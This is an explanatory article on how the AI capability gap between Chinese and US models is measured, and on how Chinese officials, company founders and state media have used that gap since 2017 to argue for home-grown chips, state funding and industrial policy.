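# How Chinese officials, companies and state media argue from the AI gap with the United States

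## How the distance between Chinese and US models is measured

Chinese leaders, AI company founders and state media often state how far China's best AI models trail the best American ones, and they use the gap to argue for Chinese-made chips, state money, models that anyone may download, or access to American hardware. American politicians and companies use many of the same figures, usually to argue for other things. The models are mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants. Frontier models are the most capable models at any given date, and the American ones come mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM).

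Hardly anyone disputes that a gap exists, but its size depends on the unit of measurement. Speakers have put it at a few percent, several months or a large multiple of computing power, and all three can be true of the same two models.

### Three units

The commonest figure is a percentage. Testers give models a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score at the end, and compare the results:

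score gap = (US score − Chinese score) ÷ US score

If an American model scores 80 percent on a test and a Chinese model scores 72 percent, the gap is 8 percentage points, or 10 percent of the American score. Press reports sometimes put the two kinds of figure side by side.

A lag is a length of time:

lag = date a Chinese model reached a given level − date a US model first reached it

To work this out one needs a history of American scores as well as the latest two.

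The remaining unit is a ratio of compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models:

compute ratio = US compute ÷ Chinese compute

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 18 times the 3.6 × 10²⁴ that DeepSeek used to train V3.1. The companies released the two models two weeks apart in August 2025. Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative. Compute is also a loose guide to quality. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored lower on Epoch AI's capability index.

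Many compute ratios compare chips or spending rather than training runs, so a multiple is hard to interpret unless the speaker names the quantity. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that a single Nvidia B200 performed about three times as many operations per second as a Huawei Ascend 910C. They also compared chip volumes. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million weaker chips to China. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, compared spending, telling a US House committee that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion in three years.

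### One pair of models, three gaps

All the numbers in this example are invented. An American company releases model A and a Chinese company releases model C on 1 September. On a popular science test, A scores 90.0 and C scores 87.3. The score gap is (90.0 − 87.3) ÷ 90.0, or 3 percent. An older American model had already scored 87.3 on 1 February, so the lag is seven months. The American company used 6 × 10²⁵ operations for training and the Chinese company used 3 × 10²⁴, so the compute ratio is 20.

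Whether a 3 percent gap means the two models are about level depends on how fast scores on that test were still rising, though someone who hears only the percentage will probably assume they are. Suppose American models had climbed from 60 to 87.3 in the year before February, then needed seven months to gain another 2.7 points because most of the remaining questions were either very hard or had faulty answer keys. The 3 percent gap would then correspond to a seven-month lag. On a harder test, C and the February model might both score 36 and A might score 60. The lag would still be seven months, but the score gap would be 40 percent.

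In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, treated AI models like students taking an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve that turns any number into a probability. The same difference in ability changes the success rate a lot in the middle of the curve and very little near the top.

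On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. A model with that lead succeeds 71 percent of the time on questions that the weaker model gets right 20 percent of the time. On questions that the weaker model gets right 97 percent of the time, the stronger one succeeds 99.7 percent of the time, so their scores differ by only 2.7 percentage points.

CAISI's results include both situations. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the last column shows the score gap calculated with the formula.

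| Test | Content | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 96% | 90% | 6% |
| FrontierScience | olympiad and research science | 79% | 74% | 6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | repairing public software | 81% | 74% | 9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 42% |
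| PortBench (unpublished) | rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71% | 32%, estimated from a sample | 55% |

Someone arguing about the gap could cite almost any figure from 0 to 55 percent from this table. CAISI also combined the results of all its tests into one score for each model, giving GPT-5.5 1,260 points and DeepSeek 800. On that scale, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

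The gaps in the top rows are small because both models score near the maximum, but the gap on FrontierScience is also small, and neither model is close to 100 there. Two of the three widest gaps are on tests whose questions are not public, which fits the suspicion that published questions end up in training data. But the widest gap is on the hacking challenges, which are public, so DeepSeek's model may just be weaker at long, multi-step tasks.

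When models score near the maximum on a test, the gap between them can look smaller than it is. UNU, the United Nations University, has noted that models now reach that point within months on tests that their designers meant to last for years. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index for that reason. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also make a gap look smaller, though the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Chan disagree about how much of China's progress it explains.

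### The latest independent estimates

On 1 May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own choice of tests had implied a lag of about two months. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results and ran the model on its own servers. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which administers US limits on chip sales to China, so an independent estimate would be useful. CAISI's next estimate was lower, at six months. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished programming test.

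Estimates for a single field can differ from the overall figure. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by four to seven months on hacking tasks, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best US models averaged 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

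Epoch AI has the longest series of estimates. It combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The 14-month lag was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The series ends in December 2025. By then no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the lag was about eight months.

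Epoch AI's definition tends to produce short lags. The Substack writer scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, and a Chinese model's score usually falls between two American ones. Suppose (inventing numbers again) that US models score 85 on 1 January and 90 on 1 June, and a Chinese model scores 87 on 1 September. The lag is eight months if measured from the American model just below it and three if measured from the one just above. A straight line drawn between the two American scores reaches 87 on 1 March, which gives a lag of six months. scaling01 prefers fitted lines, and CAISI also uses them. Epoch AI counts back to the last day on which the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model is now, treating scores within one point as equal, which gives three months in this example. The lag then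 grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a stronger model, so the figure also depends on when it is quoted.

In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated that open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and adapt, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. This gap closely approximates the one between Chinese and US models because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the most advanced American ones are closed, though a Chinese company may keep its best model closed.

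In the same spring, one careful group estimated the gap at four months and another at eight. They used different tests and definitions, and compared slightly different things. A range of four to eight months seems fair for 2026. The gap is probably in the upper half of that range for long programming tasks, where Chinese models were well behind on CAISI's unpublished test.

Artificial Analysis scores models in points on an index. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version, in which tests with private questions or held-back answers carry 60 percent of the weight. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. The best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had announced but not yet released. It scored 46, which is 21 percent lower. The change in tests widened the gap between the leader and the best open model from 3 points on the previous version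 to 12 on the new one. Less than three weeks earlier, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the gap at around 3 percent.

The gap was larger still for models whose weights had already been released. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 both scored 32, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. But the DeepSeek model scored 28 percent, against 25.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on one new component in which maintainers of real software projects set the standard for accepting a change.

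The smallest of the well-known figures comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI. The Next Web (2026) reported that the index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed."

The 2.7 percent appears to come from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style Elo ratings. Percentages of these ratings mean very little, because only the differences between ratings affect the system's predictions. In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 and the best Chinese model, a version of Kimi K3, had 1,489, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The gap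 is 1.2 percent, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce it to 0.7 percent without changing any prediction. The 18-point lead means that users would prefer the American model's answer about 53 times in 100. IT之家 warns that the ranking reflects users' taste and is not an absolute test of ability. The near-tie is informative about everyday chat, but it is poor evidence about whether a model can finish a day's programming work.

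### Export controls

Chan traces China's current push for its own chips to two rounds of export controls, the US rules that limit China's ability to buy or access advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from using TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and kept the Dutch firm ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them in October 2022 and again in 2023.

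The limits on chips apply above set performance thresholds, so Nvidia made weaker chips for China, the H800 and later the H20, that stayed below them. Washington can change what the limits cover. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, which froze Chinese orders, and in July Nvidia announced that the licences would be granted. The limits on chipmaking equipment work more slowly. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of the advanced chips made by SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, work, against 90 percent at TSMC. SMIC therefore gets little more than half as many working chips from the same amount of silicon, and each one costs more.

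Export controls act directly on the compute ratio but only indirectly on the lag, since a company short of chips can still find more efficient methods, rent computers abroad, smuggle chips or distil other models. Chan credits the controls with slowing Chinese AI in the near term but believes they may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run. Chinese firms supplied 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent before 2023. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90 percent had been trained on Western hardware. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested in late November that the controls, together with a crackdown on distillation, could stretch the lag to as much as nine months.

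### Who speaks, and with what authority

People of very different rank comment on the gap. The highest are Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Communist Party, and the Politburo, a body of some two dozen senior party officials. Their words set the direction for everyone below them. They mostly meet in private, and outsiders learn what happened from a readout, the official summary that the state news agency Xinhua usually publishes. Readouts seldom contain a figure for the gap but describe weaknesses in set phrases, and analysts look for changes in the phrasing.

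The State Council, China's cabinet, and its ministries turn that direction into plans, budgets and rules. The State Council issued the national AI plan of 2017 and the "AI Plus" programme of 2025, which aims to spread AI through industry and public services. The National Development and Reform Commission steers large investments, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the chip and software industries. Funding may follow when a ministry names a weakness. Officials at this level may worry about a different gap than companies do. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care more about putting AI to use across the economy than about reaching human-level general AI first, which would make a lag of some months at the frontier tolerable.

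Advisers and legislators come below the ministries. Deputies to the National People's Congress, the legislature, and members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body, submit proposals every March. Ministries must answer these proposals but need not adopt them. Senior scientists advise the government in a similar way, often more bluntly than a minister could. Some people hold two roles, such as Liu Qingfeng, who chairs the speech-technology company iFlytek and is a deputy to the Congress.

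Company founders have no formal authority over policy, but they are the best-informed speakers on the list because they know what their models can do and how many chips they have. They also have the most obvious interests. A founder has reason to call the gap small when seeking investors and large when seeking chips or subsidies.

State media articles vary in how closely they reflect official positions. An editorial in *People's Daily*, the Party's own newspaper, comes close to an official position. A business story in *China Daily*, which publishes in English mainly for foreigners, is less authoritative. Its October article on the gap drew on outside analysts, a dean at Tsinghua University and the former head of a state research academy, none of whom was announcing policy.

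Three official terms recur in what these speakers ask for. Self-reliance (自立自强, *zili ziqiang*) is the leadership's term for building key technologies at home instead of depending on foreign suppliers. A product meets the "independent and controllable" (自主可控, *zizhu kekong*) standard if no foreign government or firm can cut off its supply. Nvidia's H20 chip fails this standard however well it performs, as Chinese buyers found in April 2025. The "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制, *xinxing juguo tizhi*) means directing state, company and university resources at a chosen technological goal. The phrase without "new" recalls the state drives that built China's atomic bomb and its Olympic teams, while the newer version gives companies and markets a larger role. Chan compares the current chip effort to the Manhattan Project.

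None of the three terms depends on the size of the gap. An official can call for self-reliance whether Chinese models are a year behind US models or level with them, because the worry is about who controls the supply of chips.

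## Official admissions of a gap, from the 2017 plan to ChatGPT

Chinese officials were drawing policy conclusions from an AI gap with the United States years before ChatGPT, and their proposals have changed less since then than the technology has. At the time, officials had no test of general ability for comparing Chinese and American systems, so they described the gap in qualitative terms or counted papers, engineers and companies.

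### The 2017 plan

On 20 July 2017 the State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set goals up to 2030. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published an English version as *Full Translation*. In the plan's first chapter, the State Council said that AI had become a focus of competition between countries, that the main developed countries were already drawing up strategies, and that China's security situation was growing more complex. It then listed China's strengths, saying that the country ranked second in the world in scientific papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition, and that its companies had plenty of data and a huge market.

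The State Council's (国务院) 2017 AI development plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划*, admits a gap right after describing China's strengths. The English translation says "there is still a gap" between China's overall level and that of developed countries. In the blunter Chinese original, the State Council calls the gap "fairly large" (差距较大) in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment, high-end chips, major products and systems, materials, components, and software. The translation merges this list with a complaint about the lack of original results and omits "fairly large". The plan also concedes that China had far too few top specialists.

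The passage contains no figure. It compares China with "developed countries" as a group and does not single out the United States.

In the 2017 plan, the State Council wanted China's overall level in AI to be in step with the world's most advanced by 2020, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 it expected major breakthroughs in theory, some world-leading technologies and a core industry of more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030 China was to lead the world overall, with a core industry of more than a trillion yuan. Creemers and colleagues translate the 2030 goal as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center", though the Chinese phrase can also mean "a major centre". Given a definition of the core industry, anyone can check the targets in yuan, but the technical targets are harder to check because the State Council did not explain how it would measure being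 "in step".

Two of the plan's four basic principles recur in later arguments. One is to use the socialist system's ability to concentrate forces on major undertakings, which is the idea behind the new whole-nation system. The other is open source. The State Council wanted companies, universities and users to create and share technology, and in the same paragraph it asked civilian and military researchers to share theirs. The remaining two principles are to lead through technology and to let the market dominate. The plan also promised a scientific mega-project for AI, a public data library, AI supercomputing centres and support for Chinese chips and basic software.

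This argument depends only partly on the gap. China's strengths made the 2030 goal look reachable and its weaknesses made the work look urgent, but the appeal to national security would have been much the same if China had been level with the United States. A broad admission of weakness is also little help in deciding where to concentrate resources. The plan did call for data-driven models with language understanding at their core, which is a fair description of what OpenAI later built. But it listed them among eight areas of basic theory and eight key technologies, including quantum computing, swarm intelligence and virtual reality, and funding all of these would spread resources widely.

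### Two meetings in October 2018

The standing committee of the National People's Congress, which handles legislation between the annual sessions, heard a lecture on AI after its meeting of 26 October 2018, according to *CHINA-INTERNAL*, a bulletin from the Indian think tank CCAS. The speaker was Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body.

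Most of the lecture was a history of the field and a survey of its prospects. In the closing part, Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, turned to China and summed up its position in four phrases. The leadership took AI very seriously, the situation was heartening, the gap was "not small" and the outlook was promising. Unlike the State Council, Tan gave figures and compared China directly with the United States:

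| Measure | United States | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 2,039 | 1,040 | 2.0 times |
| High-quality papers in frontier areas | 1,325 | 248 | 5.3 times |
| Authors of papers in those areas | 4,804 | 2,267 | 2.1 times |
| AI professionals, according to LinkedIn | over 850,000 | over 50,000 | about 17 times |

Tan also cited a University of Oxford report that put China's AI capabilities at roughly half of America's, and a ranking of more than 100 AI chip companies with none from China in the top ten. China published more AI papers than any other country and had led in new patents since 2012, but its papers ranked only 34th in citation impact, adjusted for field.

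In 2018, too, a speaker could make the gap look almost any size by choosing the measure. The LinkedIn figure is the least reliable, because it covers only people on an American networking site and probably misses many Chinese engineers. The paper counts are better evidence of a weakness in basic research. None of these figures measures how well Chinese systems worked, and Tan thought Chinese companies were at the global forefront in uses such as face recognition and security monitoring.

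The first of Tan's eight remedies was restraint. He said that after the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, local governments, companies and venture funds had rushed into AI with unrealistic plans, and some organisations had hyped the technology for improper gain. He warned of a bubble and asked for goals that allowed for the time industrial change would take. This is unusual advice from someone describing a gap, since a gap is normally a reason to hurry.

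The second remedy was a basic research centre for AI, with support for original work. The proposal follows fairly directly from the paper counts, though the Chinese Academy of Sciences would obviously have benefited from it. Tan also wanted better coordination between the military, government, industry and universities, more training for specialists, new laws, and studies of AI's social effects. He thought China should export cheap AI to poorer countries in Asia, Africa and South America, as an alternative to what he called technological protectionism.

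The remaining remedy was an "independent and controllable" ecosystem of chips, software and platforms. To support it, Tan cited Washington's ban earlier in 2018 on American companies supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and said China must avoid repeating the disaster. The ban was good evidence that dependence was dangerous. This part of the argument did not rely on the figures in the table, because the evidence would have been just as good if Chinese researchers had been writing more top papers than American ones. Tan also counted open source among China's weaknesses, since the leading open software for building AI came from Google, Facebook and other American companies.

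On 31 October, five days after the legislators' meeting, the Politburo held a study session on AI. The members heard a lecture from an outside expert, Gao Wen, a Peking University professor on the committee that advised on carrying out the 2017 plan. General Secretary Xi Jinping then told officials to pay attention to "our shortcomings" and to ensure that core AI technologies were "firmly grasped in our own hands". He also wanted China in the front rank of AI theory. The readout, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), doesn't give a figure for the gap or mention a rival.

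Tan and Xi both drew on the 2017 plan, so the similarity between their arguments does not show that one influenced the other. Xi's version, which lower officials had to act on, left out the numbers and the warning about a bubble. The Politburo did not hold another study session on AI until April 2025, when Xi again asked for progress in basic theory, high-end chips and basic software, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Between the two sessions, *我国人工智能核心软硬件发展战略研究* (高, 符 and colleagues, 2021), a study of AI hardware and software in a Chinese engineering journal, asked for a place in top-level national planning, more research money and open-source platforms.

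### The minister and Messi

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By March 2023, when China's legislature and its main advisory body held their annual "two sessions", reporters were asking ministers about it.

On 24 February Chen Jiachang, head of the science ministry's high-technology department, told a press conference that Chinese institutes had built pre-trained models that met international standards, according to Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*. On 5 March the science minister, Wang Zhigang, was less confident. He said that everyone can make an engine, but the quality varies. He added that football is all dribbling and shooting, "but it is not easy to be as good as Messi", as translated in Global Times' *China has done a lot of planning, research in AI chatbots* (2023).

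The two officials may have had different systems in mind, since at least one of Chen's examples handled images as well as text. Even so, Wang's comparison is more revealing, because it implies that Chinese researchers knew how such models worked but had not yet built one as well as OpenAI had. Wang credited OpenAI with combining data, computing power and algorithms effectively, and with making the result respond in real time.

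Translations of Wang's remark about OpenAI differed in how far behind they made China sound. The ministry's own newspaper, 科技日报, reported him as saying that whether China could match OpenAI's results 还要拭目以待, roughly "remains to be seen" (*直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点*, 2023). State television's English service, CCTV+, translated this as "may still take some time" in *China to expand AI application scenarios to serve social, economic development* (2023). Global Times used "a lot of work to be done", and the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP used "wait and see" in *China’s ‘two sessions’ 2023* (2023).

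A second SCMP article, *China is playing catch-up in a ChatGPT world, Chinese lawmaker says*, presented this as ethical caution, as if Wang wanted China to hold back because chatbots made mistakes. In the state television transcript, his remark about ethics is a separate point. Wang's Chinese idiom expresses doubt about the outcome but gives no date or unit of measurement, so it provides no basis for treating any of the English versions as an official estimate of the lag.

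Wang did not use the admission to ask for anything. He said his ministry had launched demonstration projects such as automated docks, and that he hoped for good results from both Chinese and foreign companies.

### Liu Qingfeng's argument

Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of iFlytek and a fifth-term deputy to the National People's Congress, brought a set of proposals on large language models to the same session.

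In an interview with Yang Jie of the China Securities Journal (中国证券报), published on 5 March as part of *加速构建创新生态 深化人工智能融合应用* (2023), Liu warned that if China did not follow quickly, it would be in a passive position in the digital economy and even in some areas of scientific research. His premise was that ChatGPT might be the biggest leap in the history of AI and would change every industry.

Liu said that Chinese institutions had released a number of large models, but that none had really worked through the whole training sequence that produced ChatGPT. In that sequence, a developer first trains a model on a huge body of text (pre-training), then on examples of good answers to prompts (supervised training), and then adjusts it towards the answers that people rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Liu concluded, without giving a figure, that there was still a "significant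 gap" with ChatGPT, a phrase that Ma (2023) also reported in *NPC deputy calls for more efforts toward China's large language models*.

The request had seven parts, which 中国电子报 (2023), an electronics-industry newspaper, set out most fully. Liu wanted:

1. a long-term research effort under a state-level special project, led by top companies and joined by national laboratories;
2. pilot uses of large models across industries;
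3. Chinese-made hardware and software on which to develop the models;
4. public computing centres, with open competitions in which capable teams could bid to take on a set task;
5. a national platform to collect and share training data;
6. research on jobs that AI might replace;
7. investment agreements like the one between OpenAI and Microsoft, to keep founders and key engineers motivated.

With this programme, he said, China could go from catching up to running level and then to leading in some fields.

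The request for data and computers fits the diagnosis well, since a team that has not mastered the training sequence needs both to practise on, and few Chinese companies could afford enough of either. The demand for Chinese-made hardware fits badly, because engineers trying to close the gap quickly should use the best chips they can get, and in 2023 those were American. Liu defended this demand on grounds of security. Without self-reliance, he told the China Securities Journal, all of China's innovation would amount to putting up tall buildings "in someone else's yard". This is a respectable argument for accepting slower progress now in return for safety later, but Liu presented speed and self-reliance as one package and did not discuss the trade-off.

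### What iFlytek stood to gain

iFlytek released its own large model, Spark, in May 2023, two months after Liu spoke. A special project led by top companies would probably have had room for iFlytek, and public computing and data would have lowered its costs.

The hardware demand also suited iFlytek. Liu said in the March interview that the company was moving both its training servers and the servers that ran its products onto Chinese technology. It had little choice, because the US government had put it on an export blacklist in 2019. A policy that favoured Chinese chips would have hurt iFlytek less than rivals that could still buy from Nvidia.

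SCMP reported that Liu also wanted pilots in education, medicine and law. A year later iFlytek told Global Times that it had built its models into products for the same three fields. In a separate proposal Liu asked the government to require computer systems in local clinics to include AI warnings about misdiagnosis and wrong prescriptions. iFlytek sells a diagnostic assistant for such clinics.

The diagnosis could still be right. Wang had conceded much the same, and people with less to gain made similar requests. In April 2023 the Peking University professor Zhang Zhihua also asked for a national platform for computing and data, in an essay on his university's website (张 (2023)). He wanted it for independent developers, who had talent but could not get engineering experience without large machines. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360 and a member of the advisory body, proposed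 pairing big technology companies with research institutes, as Microsoft and OpenAI had done. Calls for home-grown technology were so common that 张, 罗 and colleagues (2023), in a policy bulletin from Shanghai, attributed them to "many deputies" at that year's sessions.

Liu's interest shows more in the choice to put "leading enterprises" at the centre, when public computing could have gone mainly to universities and small teams, as Zhang wanted.

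### What the state did in 2023 and 2024

Chinese policy documents often name the decision they carry out, which makes some connections easy to prove. The industry ministry's (工信部) action plan for 2018 to 2020, *促进新一代人工智能产业发展三年行动计划* (2017), gives implementing the 2017 AI plan as one of its purposes. The evidence of a connection is much weaker for Liu's proposals, and consists mostly of similar content and dates that fit.

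The table sets his five main requests beside the 2017 plan and the measures that came around or after March 2023.

| Liu's request | In the 2017 plan | State action in 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| National special project led by companies | AI mega-project; company-led research bases | Science ministry promises a collaborative innovation system, February 2023 |
| Pilot uses across industries | AI in medicine, education, manufacturing and other fields | AI Plus programme, March 2024 |
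| Chinese hardware and software | Chips, operating systems, development tools | Rules on generative AI encourage secure and trusted chips and software, July 2023 |
| Public computing | AI supercomputing centres | The same rules promote shared computing |
| National data platform | Public data library | The same rules promote public training data; National Data Administration opens, October 2023 |

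The middle column shows the main difficulty in crediting Liu. The State Council had promised versions of all five in 2017, along with research on employment. Of his seven requests, only the investment agreements were really new. An official who acted on any of the others in 2023 could have been following Liu, following the plan, or reacting to ChatGPT.

Two of the measures cannot have been responses to Liu. The science ministry's promise came on 24 February, before his proposals appeared in the press, when Chen answered a Reuters journalist's question about ChatGPT. Chen committed the ministry to an open and collaborative research system, wider use of AI in the economy, safety governance and international cooperation. Most of this repeated existing policy. The National Data Administration is an even clearer case. The government put its plan for the agency before the legislature on 7 March,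 two days after Liu's interview came out, which was too little time to design a state agency.

On 28 April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle many kinds of task) and to build an environment for innovation around it. In July seven agencies issued the rules on generative AI. These dealt mainly with content, safety and providers' duties, but one article covered shared computing, public training data and trusted chips. The timing and wording are consistent with influence from Liu, but equally with influence from Zhang, Zhou and dozens of others, and neither text credits any of them.

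AI Plus is the strongest candidate for a large new policy in this period. The premier launched it in his March 2024 work report, where he also promised more research on big data and AI. The policy resembles Liu's request for pilots across industries. But in an interview after the premier delivered the report, Liu called for carrying out the "AI Plus" campaign in depth (China Trade News, 2024), so on that day at least he was repeating the government's phrase. AI Plus also addresses a different problem from the one in his 2023 diagnosis, because it is about using AI rather than building better models.

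The Tsinghua University dean Zhang Yaqin told a conference in Tianjin in mid-2023 that about 100 Chinese companies had entered generative AI in six months, as Tsinghua University's *Progress in generative AI lauded* reports. In May 2024, a Chinese model passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. State research money and public computing may have helped some of these companies, but commercial entry on this scale weakens the claim that China could catch up quickly only through a state-level special project.

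China Daily's *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country* (2024) reported a bigger request from Liu that March, for a national plan for artificial general intelligence. According to China Trade News, the plan would build on the 2017 one and cover home-grown computing, shared data, testing standards, long-term research, training, law and ethics. It aimed to keep narrowing the gap with foreign countries in the underlying models while giving China an advantage in applications. The same article that presented the gap as a reason for a national plan also promoted iFlytek's Spark as China's leading model, saying it ran on fully independent and controllable computing and was quickly closing in on the world's best.

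The State Council (2025) issued its next set of detailed AI guidelines in August 2025. They were for AI Plus and included support for open-source models, but they were not the general-intelligence plan Liu had asked for.

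## Xi Jinping's April 2025 speech, Chinese chips and state money

At a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025, four months before the State Council issued those guidelines, Xi Jinping said where he thought Chinese AI was weak and what to do about it. He spoke after the members had heard and discussed a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist from Xi'an Jiaotong University. Xinhua published a readout the next day. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the readout, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society explained that leaders use such sessions to show industry and the bureaucracy what they want.

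### What Xi argued

According to Xinhua's own English version of the readout, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), Xi began by crediting better planning with a "systematic and comprehensive advancement" of China's AI capabilities. He then said that weaknesses remained in basic theory and core technologies, and that officials had to "face up to the gaps" and redouble their efforts.

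Xi's remedy was more basic research, concentrated work on high-end chips and basic software, and an independent and controllable system in which hardware and software work together. Basic software is the software that AI models run on, such as operating systems and the tools that turn code into instructions for a chip. Xi promised support through intellectual property rules, taxes and public spending, government procurement, access to facilities, and finance. He also wanted companies to lead the research, much as Liu Qingfeng had asked in 2023. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* described this as the top leadership's first explicit endorsement of company-led research.

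Xi gives two reasons for the chip effort in the speech. One is a gap. The other, which introduces the passage on chips, is that China needs breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools to gain a head start and a competitive edge. This second reason would apply even if China were already level with its rivals.

It is also unclear what kind of gap Xi meant. Helen Toner of CSET noted in the DigiChina collection that the readout does not mention generative AI, large language models, reasoning models or agents. The weaknesses Xi listed are in what goes into a model (theory, chips and software), so he may not have been thinking of a lag of some months between Chinese and American chatbots. Xi or Zheng could have quoted figures for such a lag at the meeting, but Xinhua published none.

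### "Face disparities head-on"

The key phrase is 正视差距 (*zhengshi chaju*), which means "look squarely at the gap". The State Council used the same noun, *chaju*, in 2017 when it called the gap "fairly large".

Translators rendered the phrase slightly differently. CSET's translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) has "face disparities head-on", and the newsletter Sinocism has "face these gaps squarely". Geopolitechs and the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder use "recognise", the mildest version, because people can recognise a problem without acting on it.

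The choice between singular and plural matters more. Chinese nouns do not mark the difference, so "face up to the gap" would be an equally accurate translation. All these translators chose the plural, which points back to the weaknesses in theory and core technologies, whereas the singular would have suggested a gap with a particular rival.

CSET's version has a more serious problem, because it leaves out the sentence about those weaknesses. The word "disparities" then comes straight after the praise with nothing to refer to, so a reader could easily think it means disparities with the United States. The same translation has Xi telling officials to do a good job of "writing S&T financing documents". In Chinese, to write a good essay on something is an idiom for doing it well, so Xi was telling officials to do a good job of financing science and technology.

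The readout does not name the United States; journalists abroad added the comparison. Reuters' *Xi calls for AI self-reliance amid tariff war with United States* (2025) described Xi as underlining the urgency of "closing the technology gap with the United States". The Decoder's headline, *Xi Jinping rallies China to close the AI gap*, used the singular "gap". Free Malaysia Today's *Xi says China must ‘overcome’ AI chip challenges* (2025) first reported that DeepSeek's R1 had matched its American competitors at lower cost, then added "But Xi acknowledged" that Chinese industry still had gaps. The "but" makes Xi seem to be correcting the good news about DeepSeek, but the readout does not mention DeepSeek.

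The journalists' inference is reasonable. Washington had just imposed a licence requirement on the H20, the two countries were in a tariff war, and Triolo read the passage on chips as a direct response to American policy. But what would count as success depends on whether Xi meant a gap with American models or a weakness in chips and basic software. A Chinese company could close a gap in models with imported chips, but they would not fix the weakness in China's own chips and software.

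### The state AI fund

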